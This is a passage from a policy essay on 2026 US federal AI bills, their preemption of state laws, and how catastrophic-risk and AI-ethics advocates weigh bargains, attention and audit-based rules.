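On the catastrophic-risk side, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake", and his organisation bought advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed it, partly because state laws did far more for children and consumers. Charlie Bullock, who studies catastrophic risks at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed but concluded that it would do more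 harm than good as written.

Those who refused turned down a draft that contained much of what their side had wanted for years. But Bullock's reasons were mostly about his own cause. His biggest objection was that the draft would block stronger state laws that might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as models become more dangerous. He also thought it was bad politics to cancel laws with powerful supporters, such as children's advocates, in a bill that gave those supporters nothing. He predicted that most of the AI safety community would support the draft or stay neutral if its sponsors made clear that it would override only the frontier safety laws it replaced.

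At least one writer was more enthusiastic. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with catastrophic-risk researchers, recalls that its author had called the draft "the best AI bill that Congress hasn't introduced yet". This is the closest any catastrophic-risk advocate comes to accepting broad preemption, although praise for the bill doesn't necessarily mean support for its preemption clause.

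### Paying with one's own laws

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of their draft separately as the FRONTIER Act, with much narrower preemption. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states would keep their general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors and rules for government purchases. The summary names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is meant to preempt. But it refers to "new" obligations, so it is unclear what would happen to the parts of those laws already in force.

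Under this version the catastrophic-risk camp would give up its own state laws, and several of its members were interested. Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode found it "meaningfully better" than the June draft but said important problems remained. Both remarks come from *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, and sponsors naturally select favourable remarks. Even in that release, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes auditing, asked that state laws remain in force until their federal replacements were ready.

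Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* made the same complaint more forcefully. The federal auditing system would take years to set up, but the preemption would begin at once and never expire. Carson also warned that loose drafting might let courts extend the clause to state laws that protect patients and consumers from AI. His warning is some of the better evidence of agreement in priority, because his organisation was defending laws that have little to do with catastrophes.

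The narrower clause also persuaded some outside the two camps. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but now backed the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

Trahan's press releases list no ethics group among the bill's supporters, but none seems to have opposed it simply because it covered only frontier models. AI Now and the other signatories of the June letter had said that transparency from the largest developers was worth having on its own merits. Civil rights groups have complained about what Congress leaves out. After a Senate committee considered several technology bills in August, The Leadership Conference welcomed the action in *American public is calling for federal privacy and AI guardrails* (2026) but called it a "missed opportunity" because the groups wanted protection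 against bias and discrimination.

Nobody has offered the ethics camp the opposite bargain, a strong federal discrimination law that would override SB 53, so we don't know whether it would accept. It has been willing to trade away its own laws. In 2022 the Electronic Privacy Information Center supported a federal privacy bill that would have overridden most state privacy laws and banned discriminatory uses of personal data nationwide. Bullock takes much the same position on the FRONTIER Act. Advocates in both camps will give up their own state laws for a stronger national one, but that is considerably easier than refusing a good law to protect the other camp's.

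### Could the bargain come back?

By December 2026 the three main frontier bills left stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The ethics camp would neither lose nor gain much if Congress passed any of them.

But Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and Trahan says they are still talking. Only the SAFE AI Act draft has a Republican backer. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they will still need Republican votes to get most bills through the Senate, as well as President Trump's signature. Preemption is the obvious thing for Republicans to ask for in return. Jung, whose organisation favours a national standard, argued in June that preempting state AI laws would also require a bipartisan compromise.

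### Do warnings of extinction distract people from bias?

Even without such a bargain, the two camps could harm each other by competing for attention. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the ethics camp's complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

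They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or described AI's benefits. The participants then rated how much various risks worried them.

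Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but they remained just as concerned about immediate harms. If the distraction argument were right, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, because the sample was large and random assignment rules out most other explanations. But reading a few headlines is very different from following years of news coverage, and news outlets also have to leave some stories out. People can also worry about two things at once, but a committee can't use the same meeting time for both loss of control and tenant screening.

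The legislative record is harder to interpret. The three main federal bills of December 2026 all concern frontier models, which might mean that catastrophic risk has drawn attention away from discrimination, or only that legislators were reacting to the summer's break-ins by AI agents. California passed SB 53, while AB 1018, the bill on automated decisions, never reached the governor. But AB 1018 would have imposed costs on many more organisations and had many more opponents, so it might have failed even without SB 53.

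Funding is limited too, but it does not all come from the same donors. Catastrophic-risk groups have relied heavily on Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. In October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation, Omidyar Network and eight other foundations pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme that covers subjects such as democracy, education and work. Many of these donors would probably never have funded the other camp, so money given to one camp is not necessarily taken from the other. Finding out whether one subject gains at the other's expense would require tracking grants and committee hearings over several years.

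### Do audits and reports crowd out stronger rules?

Some members of both camps have a more basic objection to the shared list. Apart from liability, the six measures mostly concern what a company must reveal and whom it must not punish. A company could publish a safety framework, hire an auditor, file its incident reports and still build the system it had planned, while telling the public that the government regulates it. Some ethics advocates want to go further and ban police use of facial recognition, break up the largest technology companies or give workers a say over the software that manages them. Some catastrophic-risk advocates want a legal limit on how capable models may become. A coalition that looks for common ground tends to leave such demands out because its members disagree about them.

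The federal bills show why this worries people. The June letter objected that even the draft's better provisions would not "keep a dangerous product off the market". Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, auditors would judge the largest developers by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could use that test to justify a very large risk. Carson objected that the developer would make this calculation itself before release, although the government could step in if the danger were imminent.

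The industry has not seemed very alarmed. TechNet, which represents technology executives, called the June draft "a constructive starting point". That fits the objection, but companies also have an ordinary reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty.

Some evidence suggests that weaker measures replace stronger ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that after the fight over SB 1047, state bills on frontier AI focused more on transparency and less on liability. But Governor Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, the stronger bill. Its supporters may have turned to transparency because of that defeat, in which case transparency didn't cause it.

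Defenders of the shared list reply that these measures produce the evidence needed for stronger rules. A regulator can't sensibly limit a dangerous capability without a way to measure it, and a ban on a hiring tool is easier to defend in court with records of whom the tool rejected. Bullock writes that the state transparency laws were always meant as a foundation for later efforts. He adds that a government can't build technical expertise in a few days or months, so it should start before it has to make hard decisions.

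On frontier AI, events have partly supported this reply. Fifteen months after California settled for SB 53, a disclosure law, Congress had a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would let CAISI require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. But the summer's break-ins were much of the reason for this shift, and they came to light through voluntary disclosures, not through SB 53.

The ethics camp has less reason to be confident. New York City has required bias audits since 2023 but has not added a passing score, and Colorado replaced its AI discrimination law with a weaker one before the original took effect. Still, procedural rules can coexist with bans. The European Union's AI Act requires documentation and incident reports and also bans some uses of AI, including most software that claims to read people's emotions at work or in school.

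The defenders' reply also assumes somebody will be free to pass the stronger rules later. Bullock feared the June draft would lock in a framework suited to the models of 2026, even though its preemption was supposed to end after three years. The July version had no end date. If Congress set a permanent ceiling and the audits then showed that frontier developers were taking unacceptable risks, a state that wanted to act would first have to persuade Congress to change the law.
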